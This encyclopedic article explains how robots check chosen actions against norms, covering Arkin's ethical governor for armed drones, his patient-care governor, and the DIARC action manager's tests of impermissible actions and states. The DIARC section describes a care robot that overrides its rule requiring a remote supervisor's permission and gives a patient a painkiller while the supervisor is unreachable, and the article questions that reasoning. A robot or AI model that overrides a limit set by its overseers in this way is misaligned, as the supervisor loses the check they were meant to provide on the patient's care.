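# How robots check a chosen action for norm violations before carrying it out

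## Checking an action between choosing it and carrying it out

In robotics, norm checking means testing a chosen action against rules of conduct before the robot carries it out. The robot's controller or planner, the software that works out what to do, proposes a *candidate action*. Separate software, the *checker*, compares that action with a set of *norms*, which are rules about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given situation. The robot carries out the action if it passes and otherwise has to do something else. Choosing that alternative is one of the harder parts of the design.

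Checking a robot's chosen action before it acts is part of machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave acceptably toward people and each other. In 2008, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed one of the first detailed designs, which aimed to make armed robots obey the laws of war.

A separate checker is practical because engineers can read and change its norms without changing the planner. They can also add it to a planner nobody fully understands, since the checker needs only the proposed plan. However, it runs only after the planner has made its choice, so it can reject a bad plan but cannot by itself produce a good one.

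### From a goal to a moving arm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives the classic picture of an artificial agent, which senses, models, plans and then acts. Many robots divide the later part of that sequence into layers. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a standard three-layer arrangement that the roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield used on a small humanoid robot. The top layer generates goals, such as "deliver package". The middle layer turns each goal into tasks, such as "pick up object", and the bottom layer turns each task into motor commands, such as "move arm up". Vanderelst and Winfield added a fourth layer, which predicts how a planned action will affect the robot and its surroundings.

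A checker can work on tasks or on motor commands, but each layer lacks information it needs. People word norms in terms of tasks and situations, such as "keep the exit clear" or "do not hand medicine to a child". A motor command contains only joint angles and speeds, so a checker that works on motor commands must translate them back into the terms the norms use. A checker that works on tasks already has those terms but has no information about the path the arm will take, and an acceptable "pick up object" can still end with the robot's elbow hitting someone in the face. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Computational Machine Ethics* that a mathematical proof about a robot's high-level decisions does not rule out faults in the program at the lower level of control.

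### Three places where norms can enter

A designer can bring norms in while the robot generates its options, while it ranks them, or after it has settled on one.

Designers can apply a norm when the robot generates options, which limits the actions it considers. A planner with no "throw" among its actions will never propose throwing a box to a colleague. They can also apply the norm when the robot ranks its options, usually by attaching a penalty to the bad ones. The robot can then weigh a small breach against a large benefit, which is sometimes useful. However, a large enough benefit can outweigh any breach, so the robot's choice depends on the values assigned to penalties and benefits. Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid used penalties of this sort, and Nallur points out that a single typing error in the code could reverse such a robot's priorities.

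A *post-selection check* comes after both. Nallur calls the usual form a rule-based governor. The agent submits its plan to the governor and acts only if the governor allows it. Designers can also put checks in more than one of these places. According to Nallur, Arkin's architecture offers a governor, an "ethical behavioural control" that constrains plans to yield ethical behaviour, and an "ethical adaptor" that transforms unethical actions into ethical ones.

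In robots that learn, generating actions and ranking them are not clearly separate steps. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, using numerical rewards and penalties to form a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each state. Most researchers who want such an agent to behave well work on the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) sorted the literature by which component the researchers had modified. They list 22 works under the reward function, 8 under the policy, and one that changed the set of actions open to the agent. The tasks are often games. In one, the agent has to learn to play a vegan Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. In another, rubbish blocks the agent's way, and it must learn to carry the rubbish to a bin instead of throwing it at the other agents. The norm affects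 such an agent's choices through training, and the agent carries out the action its policy chooses without a further check unless somebody adds one.

### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

The three basic terms come from deontic logic, a branch of logic for statements about what ought to be. Any one of them is enough to define the other two. To forbid an action is to make its omission obligatory. A permitted action is one that no norm forbids, and an obligatory action is one whose omission no norm permits. In symbols, with O for obligatory, P for permitted and F for forbidden:

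F(a) = O(not a), P(a) = not F(a), O(a) = not P(not a)

If a checker treats whatever its norms do not forbid as permitted, an action may pass either because it is harmless or because nobody thought of it. Nallur counts this among the main weaknesses of rule-based governors, because the designer must decide in advance which rules to include and a robot will meet situations the designer did not foresee. Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, go further and call it impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance, so they want robots to learn norms and update them. They also describe norms as graded, which the three terms alone do not capture. Leaving a cupboard open and hitting a person may both be forbidden, and a robot that must do one of them needs to know which is worse.

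A robot can also break an obligation by standing still. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which several research groups have tried to implement, forbids a robot to hurt people or to let them get hurt by doing nothing. A checker that examines only the actions a planner sends to it will miss violations by inaction, because the planner sends no action when the robot stays still. Treating waiting as a candidate action fixes this. Every option, including waiting, may then violate some norm, in which case the robot faces a *moral dilemma*.

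### The box and the fire exit

Suppose a delivery robot's planner proposes putting a box down in front of a fire exit. A checker that looks up "put down box" in a list of forbidden actions will allow this, because no norm forbids putting boxes down in general.

The list would need a separate entry for each way the robot could block a fire exit, such as putting a box down in front of it, pushing a trolley there or parking there to recharge. It is simpler to define a blocked exit as an *impermissible state*, a condition that the robot must not bring about by any action, and to reject any action that would produce it. For this the checker needs an *outcome prediction*, an estimate of what the action will lead to. In the case of the box, the estimate takes two steps: putting the box down at this spot leaves it there, and a box there blocks the exit.

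Testing actions is still useful when the robot also tests states. Suppose the box belongs to somebody else, and the planner proposes lifting the lid, looking inside and closing it again. Afterwards the box, its contents and the corridor are exactly as they were, so a test of the resulting state finds no violation. But opening other people's boxes is an *impermissible action*, which means it is forbidden whatever it leads to.

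State tests are also difficult to apply when someone else has already blocked the exit, because almost anything the robot does next, including waiting, leaves it blocked. A checker that rejected actions on that ground alone would rule out nearly every action, even the first step toward clearing the obstruction. The designer therefore has to decide whether the norm covers only states the robot causes or also existing states it leaves unchanged.

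Nallur makes a related distinction between rules, which typically specify what a robot may do in which context, and constraints, which specify what must not happen. Nallur sees a strong advantage in constraints because a robot that satisfies one is mathematically certain never to reach the excluded state. That certainty applies only within the robot's model of the world. If the model misplaces the fire exit by a metre, the box can still block the door even though the proof is valid.

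### Rules, consequences and explicit norms

The two tests reflect an old division in moral philosophy. Deontological theories judge an action by whether it fits a rule or duty, and consequentialist theories judge it by how much good or harm it causes. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, illustrate this with a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man being harassed by teenagers. A consequentialist approves because the pain she spares him outweighs the teenagers' amusement, while a deontologist approves because she has a duty to help people in distress.

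A checker that tests predicted states combines rule-based and consequence-based ethics. It predicts an action's consequences but does not weigh them against each other, so a blocked exit fails the test however much time the robot would save by leaving the box there. Such systems are hard to classify. Tolmeijer and colleagues list Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid, which follows a version of Asimov's laws, as consequentialist, while Zhong and colleagues classify the same robot as rule-based. Both classifications are reasonable, because the laws are rules that mostly regulate outcomes.

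Software implementations of deontology leave some of it out. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe John, who means to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but accidentally tells her the truth because he is misinformed himself. A follower of Kant would still call this wrong because of what John intended. A list of forbidden actions doesn't represent his intention. The nearest equivalent in robotics to checking intention is testing whether a harm is a means to the robot's goal or only a side effect of pursuing it.

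Many machines avoid doing harm without consulting any norms. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished *implicit* from *explicit* ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built it that way. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which pays out the right sum although nothing in it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents norms and reasons from them, somewhat as a chess program represents the board and works out which moves are legal. The lowest level of Moor's scheme contains machines that merely have an ethical effect, such as the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved children in Qatar's camel races. The highest contains full ethical agents, which can make ethical judgments and justify them. So far only humans qualify.

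Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that it is debatable whether an aircraft's autopilot, a standard example of the implicit kind, is an agent. Moor's scheme still works reasonably well for classifying robots. A robot with a speed limit built into its motors is implicit, while one with a checker is explicit because someone can open the file, read the norm about fire exits and change it. An agent that learned the same behaviour from rewards is closer to the implicit kind, like a cash machine, because its policy contains no written norm to read.

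### How much testing these systems have had

Machine ethics has produced many more designs than trials. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up the references, and ended up with 49 papers describing 48 machines. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as talking the reader through an example. The rest split about evenly between tests and formal proofs. Around a quarter used a real or simulated robot. Only 27% of the machines processed their input automatically, which is at least as important for a check that must run in the moment before a robot moves. For the others, a person first had to prepare the description of the situation in some way.

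Zhong and colleagues' 2025 survey, five years later, found something similar. Nearly 50% of the papers that start from stated principles rather than examples lack any evaluation. The two surveys' figures measure nearly the same thing, because Zhong and colleagues do not count a talked-through scenario as an evaluation. The figures do not establish a trend, though, because the 2025 survey covers a representative selection of the field and is not meant to be complete. The trials on physical robots that it describes are small. Winfield's group used e-pucks, which are little wheeled robots, with a virtual hole as the danger and other robots standing in for people. Vanderelst and Winfield used two NAO humanoids, one of which played the human.

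Research on learning agents includes more experiments, but Vishwanath and colleagues found that teams shared very few test settings. They also found that researchers generally compared their agent with one that had no ethics at all, which is a weak test. Many of the settings were grid worlds, simple simulated boards with forbidden squares, and the reviewers often found it hard to see what was specifically ethical about them. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, a bachelor's thesis (Hajdas, 2025), reviewed nine systems built on software models of human cognition. Only one ran on a physical robot, and its developers were among those who described no formal validation.

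Testing is difficult partly because a test needs a right answer. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider where that answer could come from. Ordinary people disagree across cultures and can all be wrong, ethicists disagree too, and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, including most lies. A proof also depends on a right answer, because it assumes that someone has already written a correct specification. A checker is easier to assess than a machine that reasons about morality from scratch, because we can test whether it stopped what its own norms forbid. Running the robot can't show whether those norms are right.

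### Comparing one checker with another

With so few shared tests, comparison has to go by design, and four questions bring out most of the differences.

The checker may examine the action's name, the state the action should lead to, a simulated run of events, or the role each effect plays in the robot's plan.

The *horizon* of a check is how far ahead it looks. A robot that sets a box on a trolley passes a one-step check, even if the next step in its plan is to push the trolley up against the fire exit. Some researchers therefore check whole plans instead of single actions. This detects the problem with the trolley, but it requires predictions further ahead, which are more likely to be wrong.

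A governor that only allows or disallows actions leaves the planner to find an alternative, and the planner may propose a similar action with the same problem. When the extra layer in Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid robot predicted a violation, it interrupted the controller and also set new goals. The robot returned to its previous goals after meeting the new ones.

When no action is permissible, stopping is not always safe, since a robot that stops in front of a fire exit blocks it. Some situations may call for an *override*, a decision to carry out a forbidden action because not doing so would be worse. For this, someone must already have told the robot what counts as worse.

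## Arkin's ethical governor: vetoing a forbidden use of force

In Ronald Arkin's design for armed robots, a robot holds its fire if its proposed attack fails the check. Arkin circulated the idea in a 2007 report and published it in 2008. By 2009 his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with funding from the US Army Research Office, had a prototype running in simulation. MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007) quotes the abstract of the first report, where Arkin lists "post facto suppression of unethical behavior" first among his recommendations, before building ethical limits into the robot's behaviour from the start.

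Arkin called the part that does the suppressing an *ethical governor*, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe bounds. It sits between the behavioural controller, which proposes actions in response to what the robot senses, and the actuators, which carry them out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as largely a "bolt-on component", so engineers could add it to a robot that already works. It reviews only lethal actions. For a proposed lethal action a, its output is:

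G(a) = a if a is ethically permissible, and ∅ if it is not

The symbol ∅ stands for the null response, in which the robot does not fire. The prototype robot then continues its mission. In their 2012 account, Arkin and his co-authors also allow the governor to substitute an acceptable alternative.

Since ∅ is always available and always counts as permissible, this robot never faces a moral dilemma. If its orders require it to fire and the laws of war forbid it, the robot holds fire. Holding fire could still lead to deaths, for instance among soldiers who needed the robot's help, but the governor does not check for this. Defaulting to inaction is cautious for a weapon, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that can hurt people by failing to act.

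### From sensor data to a verdict

When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first converts the sensor data, the mission details and the proposal itself into logical assertions, which are true-or-false statements such as "the target is near a medical facility". The governor posts these assertions on a "blackboard", a memory that its other parts can read, and recomputes them for every proposal.

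The governor then fetches its norms, which Arkin's group calls constraints, from two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which seldom change, and editing them requires a special "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire on a particular mission. The governor ignores any constraint marked as inactive.

A logic interpreter tests the prohibitions first, and a single true one is enough to veto the attack. If all of them are false, it tests the obligations, at least one of which must be true. With prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ and obligations O₁ to Oₙ, the attack passes this stage if:

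not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ)

The governor vetoes an attack that no rule forbids unless an order requires it, whereas ordinary deontic logic would permit the attack. The main weakness of rule lists is that they miss cases nobody thought of. Requiring an order partly protects against this, because a robot with no applicable orders holds its fire. The protection is weaker when the orders are broad. One obligation in the prototype was to engage enemy convoys, and under such an order, a missing prohibition can allow an attack that the governor should have vetoed.

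All this happens only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. The robot must also have identified the target with a minimum level of certainty, which somebody sets before the mission. Its perception system attaches a certainty value to each identification. If the value is too low, the robot could manoeuvre for a better look.

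After a veto, the governor blocks the signal to the actuators and reports which constraint failed, so that the robot's planning software or a human commander can find another course. A separate branch handles people who have surrendered or been wounded. The robot reclassifies them as noncombatants and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

### What one constraint contains

Arkin's group published the full contents of one prohibition, which concerns cultural property:

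| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target. The two descriptions and the origin are there for human readers. The interpreter evaluates the logical form, which doesn't match the full description. The law protects buildings from attack, but the formula is true whenever an identified target is near a landmark, even if the attack wouldn't touch the landmark, so the formula is stricter than the law in this respect. A programmer also has to decide how near counts as "within proximity", because the law doesn't give a distance.

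In the previous section's terms, this constraint makes an action impermissible in a given situation. It does not describe an impermissible state, because it does not depend on the attack's consequences, which the governor predicts only at its next stage.

### Weighing the expected harm

An attack that passes the logical tests must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and their property is not excessive for the military aim. A person rates the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5. The governor then searches the available weapons and release positions, discards every option that would violate a prohibition, and looks for the remaining option with the least expected harm. If even that option would do more harm than the target's rating allows, the governor vetoes the attack.

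The prototype set these limits:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The values were hypothetical, but they show how much the verdict depends on the person who rates the target. At level 5, the table allows any amount of damage, and the prohibitions are the only remaining limit.

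The search follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect can excuse harm to bystanders that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Walzer added that the attacker must also try to reduce that harm. As Arkin and colleagues present it, the governor therefore combines two kinds of ethics. Its prohibitions are absolute, and it compares casualties only among the options they allow.

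The governor predicts the outcome of a strike by drawing circles of stored sizes around the point of impact and counting the people and buildings inside them. The prediction covers only a single action and does not simulate how anyone nearby might move.

### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone flew a set route with permission to attack enemy forces inside marked zones. For the demonstration, the controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so only the governor could block a forbidden attack.

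In one scenario, based loosely on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers are inside a permitted zone, and the drone has identified them with confidence. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the table above applies. The governor vetoes the attack and reports the reason.

This is the right result, but the governor reaches it because of where the soldiers are. For this case, Arkin's group lists assertions that the target is a group of soldiers, that it is in the zone and that it is near a landmark, but none about a funeral. If the same mourners had gathered in an open field, the cultural-property prohibition would not have protected them.

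The other scenario involves a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies at first, and the order to engage convoys creates the obligation to attack. The governor then searches for a firing position. It rejects any from which the blast would damage the hospital, which the laws of war protect, or the apartment building, where the damage would be too great for a target of this rating. It permits the attack from a position that spares both buildings, although anyone in the taxi may die.

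Here the governor changes the attack instead of vetoing it, and allows it even though a civilian may die. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the necessity rating and the table, and with a rating of 1 the software would have held fire.

The two cases are demonstrations without statistics. They show that the program runs as its designers intended in situations they chose, using norms and numbers they supplied. The drone identified its targets correctly both times, so the scenarios do not test what happens when it mistakes a wedding for a troop gathering. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the aim was to prove the concept and that his group never claimed to have found the best method.

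### The parts around the governor

The governor is the last of several safeguards in Arkin's architecture. An *ethical behavioural control* applies constraints inside each of the robot's behaviours so that, ideally, the controller never proposes a forbidden attack. A *responsibility advisor* deals with the human operator's responsibility for what the robot does. The demonstrations left out the behavioural control, which made it easier to see what the governor does but made the controller more aggressive than a finished robot's should be.

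An *ethical adaptor* covers cases in which the governor permits an attack and the result is worse than it predicted. The adaptor restricts what the robot can do afterwards and leaves the action under review unchanged, so Nallur's summary that it turns unethical actions into ethical ones is a little misleading. It sets the restrictions using a number that Arkin's group calls guilt, though they add that the robot feels nothing and that the word refers only to this variable.

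After each attack the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. The added guilt is a weighted sum, multiplied by a factor that falls as the mission becomes more important. (The full model also has a threshold and an operator's adjustment, neither of which affects the example below.) The factor is 1 for a mission of low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. In the published example, the robot predicts no civilian harm, but two noncombatants die and a building suffers heavy damage:

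guilt = 0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The 2 is the number of deaths, each with a weight of 1. The 50 is for civilian casualties one step above the level that the target's necessity allowed, and the 25 is for structural damage one step above the allowed level. Another term, which is zero here, gives infinite weight to casualties on the robot's own side.

The designers chose these weights arbitrarily and described them as placeholders. Under these weights, the two deaths themselves contribute 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest comes from exceeding the allowance. If the governor had predicted the deaths of the people in the taxi, each death would have added at most one point. The variable is a poor measure of harm because it mainly measures how far the harm exceeded what the rules allowed.

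Guilt can only rise during a mission. As it passes set thresholds, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. In the example, the adaptor disables one class of weapon after the first attack. A second attack kills more civilians than predicted and raises guilt to its maximum of 100. The robot can then no longer fire, though it can still carry out reconnaissance. Only an operator's override or a review after the mission restores its weapons.

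The adaptor makes the robot less dangerous without identifying the cause of the error, so a faulty sensor and a bad damage estimate lead to the same restriction. Arkin's group had planned, but not built, a review stage that could add new prohibitions after a mission. Arkin told Weng that the group deliberately kept machine learning out of the military system because they feared that a robot in the field would begin to generalise about whom it could target.

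### A governor for patient care

Arkin later adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so that a patient looks blank while feeling strong emotion. Caregivers misread this, which harms the relationship. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin describe a robot they designed to be present during the conversation and intervene when someone's dignity is at risk.

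The *intervening governor* resembles the military governor in architecture, with sensor data, logical assertions and a blackboard, but it checks what the people are doing instead of what the robot is about to do. It outputs an action for the robot to perform, whereas the military governor could only grant or deny permission to fire. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each of which leads to a response. In effect, the robot stays quiet unless a rule calls for it to respond.

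Four of the six rules prohibit yelling, foul language, interrupting and prolonged silence. The other two require the patient to stay until the session ends and require everyone to be safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes, then checks whether the voice exceeds that average by a set margin for a set time. It might respond by turning its head to the patient and suggesting that they calm down. If several rules apply, safety comes first, and the robot drops responses that have already failed.

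Five of the six rules concern only the patient's conduct, and only the rule about safety mentions the caregiver. A caregiver who shouts or talks over the patient breaks none of these rules, which is odd in a system meant to protect patients from stigma. This may be partly because Shim and Arkin took the rules on anger from material that included a treatment manual for substance abuse, in which the angry patient is the problem that staff have to manage. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules objected that some of the responses blamed patients, and Shim and Arkin revised those responses.

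By 2017 they and a colleague, Michael Pettinati, had put the system on a humanoid robot. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes how they recorded simulated interventions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the robot had responded appropriately. Unlike the military demonstrations, this study used judges from outside the laboratory. But they only watched a robot correct an actor, which is much easier than being corrected themselves.

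### Can the robot tell who is a target?

Every test in the military governor relies on the assertions being true. If the robot mistakes a farmer for a soldier, the governor will apply its rules correctly and still permit an attack it should forbid. The certainty threshold helps only if the robot's certainty is reliable, and a robot can be highly certain of a wrong identification.

Arkin and colleagues conceded that in most situations the technology of 2012 could not tell combatants from civilians. They expected robots to eventually do this better than people, because robots can process data faster, carry more kinds of sensors and draw on information from many other machines. The governor itself does nothing to bring about this improvement in perception.

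Arkin's other reply is to limit where such robots would operate. He told Weng that they belong in very narrow situations within wars between states, and not in counter-insurgency, where fighters and civilians mix. The philosopher Robert Sparrow partly agrees. His *Robots and respect* concludes that the critics have not shown autonomous weapons to be inherently incapable of discrimination, and that some constrained uses might be ethical. But Sparrow thinks their use against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. Arkin's examples of narrow situations are clearing buildings and countering snipers, which often happen in cities and against infantry, so limiting a robot to a narrow task does not always make it easy to tell fighters from civilians.

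### Is a veto moral reasoning?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that the comparison with Watt's governor is misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants it to stay within its limits, so the governor serves the owner's interest. But an army may want to carry out an attack that its ethical governor ought to forbid, and the army also controls the governor. Matthias argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible.

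The operator's powers in Arkin's design partly support this objection. Operators can override constraints and the guilt limit, and people on the same side write the rules of engagement and rate the targets. The two-key permission makes it harder to change the laws of war in the robot's memory, but the same army may hold both keys. In *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias suggests public code and independent designers as a remedy. This would address the conflict of interest without changing the algorithm, but he doubts that any army would agree to it.

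In the same interview Matthias argues that rules of engagement contradict each other. Arkin's book quotes rules from the Kosovo conflict that protect civilian objects but also make any enemy aircraft flying in enemy airspace a legitimate target, which on Matthias's reading would include airliners. The governor can handle this conflict because it tests prohibitions first, so a robot that recognised the airliner as civilian would hold its fire. The example is better evidence that soldiers write rules carelessly. If they do, some of the errors will be missing prohibitions, which testing prohibitions first cannot fix.

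Matthias also objects that the governor treats morality as the correction of deviations from a reference action, much as a thermostat corrects temperature. This leaves out conscience and dissent. People have sometimes saved lives by refusing immoral orders, including under the Third Reich. A robot with a governor can refuse an order that breaks its constraints, but it has no basis for objecting to the constraints themselves, so if a government wrote persecution into them, the governor would enforce it.

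Arkin's replies mostly accept this limit. He told Weng that nobody can at present capture all of human morality, or even all the laws of war, in a program, and that his system needs only the rules for its situation. Some critics object that a robot has no compassion. Arkin and colleagues answer that the laws of war already contain a good deal of it, so a robot that obeys them strictly does show compassion toward civilians and the wounded. That is a fair claim about how the robot would treat people, but it doesn't show that the robot reasons morally, because the people who drafted the laws did that reasoning.

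A veto can prevent a war crime without any moral reasoning behind it. The objection applies more strongly to the word "ethical", which may lead people to trust the machine with decisions it cannot make. A post on the Oxford politics blog raises the concern that a fully autonomous governor would replace human judgment with a calculation. In Arkin's design, people still do much of the judging, but they do it before the mission, when they set the thresholds and rate the targets without knowing about the taxi.

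### After the military project

The military project ended around 2010. Arkin never intended the prototype for use in the field, and according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM, it was not clear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use the system. His later research moved away from the single veto. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) proposed a robot that consults several ethical theories and uses modelled emotions to choose between their recommendations. One test case is whether a robot should deliberately lose a game to a child.

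Machine ethics was still a young field in 2025. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, considered it far less urgent than the ethics of the people who build and use robots, where work on standards had already begun. Arkin's basic arrangement is nevertheless still in use in 2026. Some robots take their plans from a language model, and a separate filter can block an action before it reaches the motors.

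## The DIARC architecture: testing for impermissible actions and states

Arkin's governor could always hold fire, but a robot that looks after a sick person has no such fallback, because leaving the patient alone can also do harm. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University and the psychologist Bertram Malle at Brown University addressed this problem in 2014. In their design, a robot whose planned action would break a norm first looks for another way to do its job. If it finds none, it may break the norm deliberately.

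Researchers began building this check into DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect Reflection Cognition), the software that runs the robots in Scheutz's laboratory. DIARC is a *cognitive architecture*, a system that combines vision, language, reasoning and movement. Scheutz, Williams and colleagues explain in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture* that its components run in parallel and exchange messages as logical expressions. A person can teach the robot a new norm in ordinary language while it is working.

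The *Action Manager* component carries out the robot's tasks by following an *action script*, a sequence of actions that should achieve a given goal. Every action has conditions that must hold before it starts, while it runs and when it ends. For example, a robot might need a free hand before it picks up a bottle, and the bottle should be in that hand afterwards.

### A patient in pain and a supervisor out of reach

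Scheutz and Malle's *Think and Do the Right Thing* describes a robot that cares for a largely immobile patient at home. The robot must keep the patient's pain as low as possible, and it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One day the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug is appropriate and would have no side effects, but it repeatedly fails to reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down.

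In deontic logic, with O for "obligatory" and ◇ for "physically possible", the conflict looks like this:

| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no permission → O(not give) | Rule |
| 2 | pain → O(give) | Rule |
| 3 | no permission | Fact |
| 4 | pain | Observation |
| 5 | O(not give) | From 1 and 3 |
| 6 | O(give) | From 2 and 4 |
| 7 | not ◇(give and not give) | Logic |

The robot has two duties and can fulfil only one of them. This is not yet a logical contradiction, since an agent can have incompatible duties without any statement being both true and false. It becomes one if the robot also accepts the principle, associated with Kant, that "ought implies can":

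O(A) → ◇A

Steps 5 and 6 combine into O(give and not give). Kant's principle then implies that it is possible to both give the drug and not give it, which contradicts step 7. A robot that uses the principle must therefore drop one of its other assumptions.

Scheutz and Malle suggest that the same principle might resolve the robot's dilemma. If ought implies can, the robot has no duty to obtain permission while the connection is down, because it can't. Scheutz and Malle then let it drop rule 1 as well, which leaves only the duty to relieve pain. The robot gives the painkiller and records its reasoning for the supervisor.

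Dropping rule 1 is the doubtful step. The robot can't obtain permission, but it can still obey a rule against giving drugs without permission by not giving any. Kant's principle therefore leaves rule 1 in force, and the robot needs a further assumption to drop it, for instance that the rule exists only to make it ask. Many rules about medication exist to prevent unsupervised doses, and a robot that reasoned this way about all of them would treat every network failure as permission. The conclusion seems acceptable here mainly because the drug is harmless by assumption, but the supervisor was supposed to judge whether it was.

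A human carer might hand over the painkiller too. Scheutz and Malle think this would depend on how bad the pain was, how much empathy the carer felt, and whether the carer was willing to ignore strict orders and could justify doing so afterwards. They also argue that such conflicts arise easily. If both doing and not doing something would hurt somebody, an order either way puts an obedient robot in a dilemma.

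### Why a list of forbidden actions falls short

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz considers a designer who gives a robot a list of actions to skip. Standing still can also be wrong, so the designer adds it to the list. In some situations, the robot then has no action left to choose.

At that point the robot could choose the action with the highest *utility*, a measure of how well an action serves its goals. But utility may not reflect how serious each violation is. Scheutz also thinks that some violations, such as killing a person, should never enter the comparison.

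If moral costs are added to the utility, the designer has to change their weight relative to ordinary costs from one situation to the next. In Scheutz's example, a robot finds a severely wounded person and can either carry them to hospital or call for help and wait. If carrying the person uses a lot of energy, the robot may decide to wait, although energy should not count when a life is at stake. In most other situations, saving energy is a good reason to prefer one action to another. Knowing when to change the weight already takes moral judgment. Scheutz concludes that robots need to reason explicitly about obligations and norms.

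### Testing the action

Scheutz and Malle's Action Manager still uses a list, but adds several steps for cases in which the list rules out the planned action. Each script receives a set of impermissible actions when it starts, so the set can vary with the situation. The Action Manager then goes through every action in the script:

1. If the action is not in the set, the robot may carry it out.
2. If the action is in the set, the Action Manager searches for a permissible alternative. It may ask the robot's task planner for a complete new plan.
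3. If it finds no alternative, it consults a *moral reasoner*, provided the robot has one, about whether to override the prohibition.
4. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action. Otherwise the script fails.

The action stays in the impermissible set after an override, so a robot that once gave a painkiller without permission would have to repeat the search the next time.

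In the elder-care case, giving the drug would be in the set of impermissible actions for as long as the robot lacked permission. The robot could first try moving the patient into a more comfortable position. If that didn't help, the moral reasoner would have to weigh giving an unauthorised dose against leaving the patient in pain. Scheutz and Malle include a place for this judgment in the software but don't specify how the robot would make it, although it is the hardest part of the case.

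When a script fails, the robot does not do what it had planned, and the Action Manager does not test that outcome against any norm. A robot without a moral reasoner would therefore leave the patient in pain.

Someone also has to decide what goes into the set. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz suggests starting with the law and broad principles such as "don't steal" and "be polite", then adapting them to the culture and adding local norms. Many local norms are unwritten. For example, few programmers would think to list the norm against holding an open umbrella over your head in a meeting.

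### Testing the state

The second extension lets a script specify a goal state without specifying how the robot reaches it. This suits the way people give instructions, as in Scheutz and Malle's example, "keep the patient hydrated". Such a script also receives a set of impermissible states.

The computer can easily check whether a goal state is in the set by comparing it with each entry. But a state that isn't in the set can still bring about one that is. Suppose the goal is a locked bedroom door, to stop a confused patient from wandering at night. If the only water is in the kitchen, the locked door implies that the patient cannot drink, which is a forbidden state. To find this out, the robot has to derive the consequence from the goal and what it knows about the house and the patient. The Action Manager therefore needs a formal reasoning system as well as a list.

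A robot that checks a goal state by searching for a proof that it implies a forbidden state may never finish. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but if the goal is harmless, the search can keep producing further conclusions forever. Logicians have known since 1936 that this problem has no general solution in first-order logic, the standard logic for general statements about objects.

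Restricting the robot to a fixed list of objects and simple facts guarantees that the search ends, though it may still take too long. The restriction also suits DIARC poorly, because its developers want it to handle objects and places it has never met. The alternative is to stop the search after a set time or number of steps, but the designer must then decide whether an unfinished search counts as a pass or a failure. Counting it as a pass means the robot will miss violations that take many steps to derive, while counting it as a failure means it will refuse harmless goals. Scheutz and Malle wrote in 2014 that it was not clear how best to set this limit.

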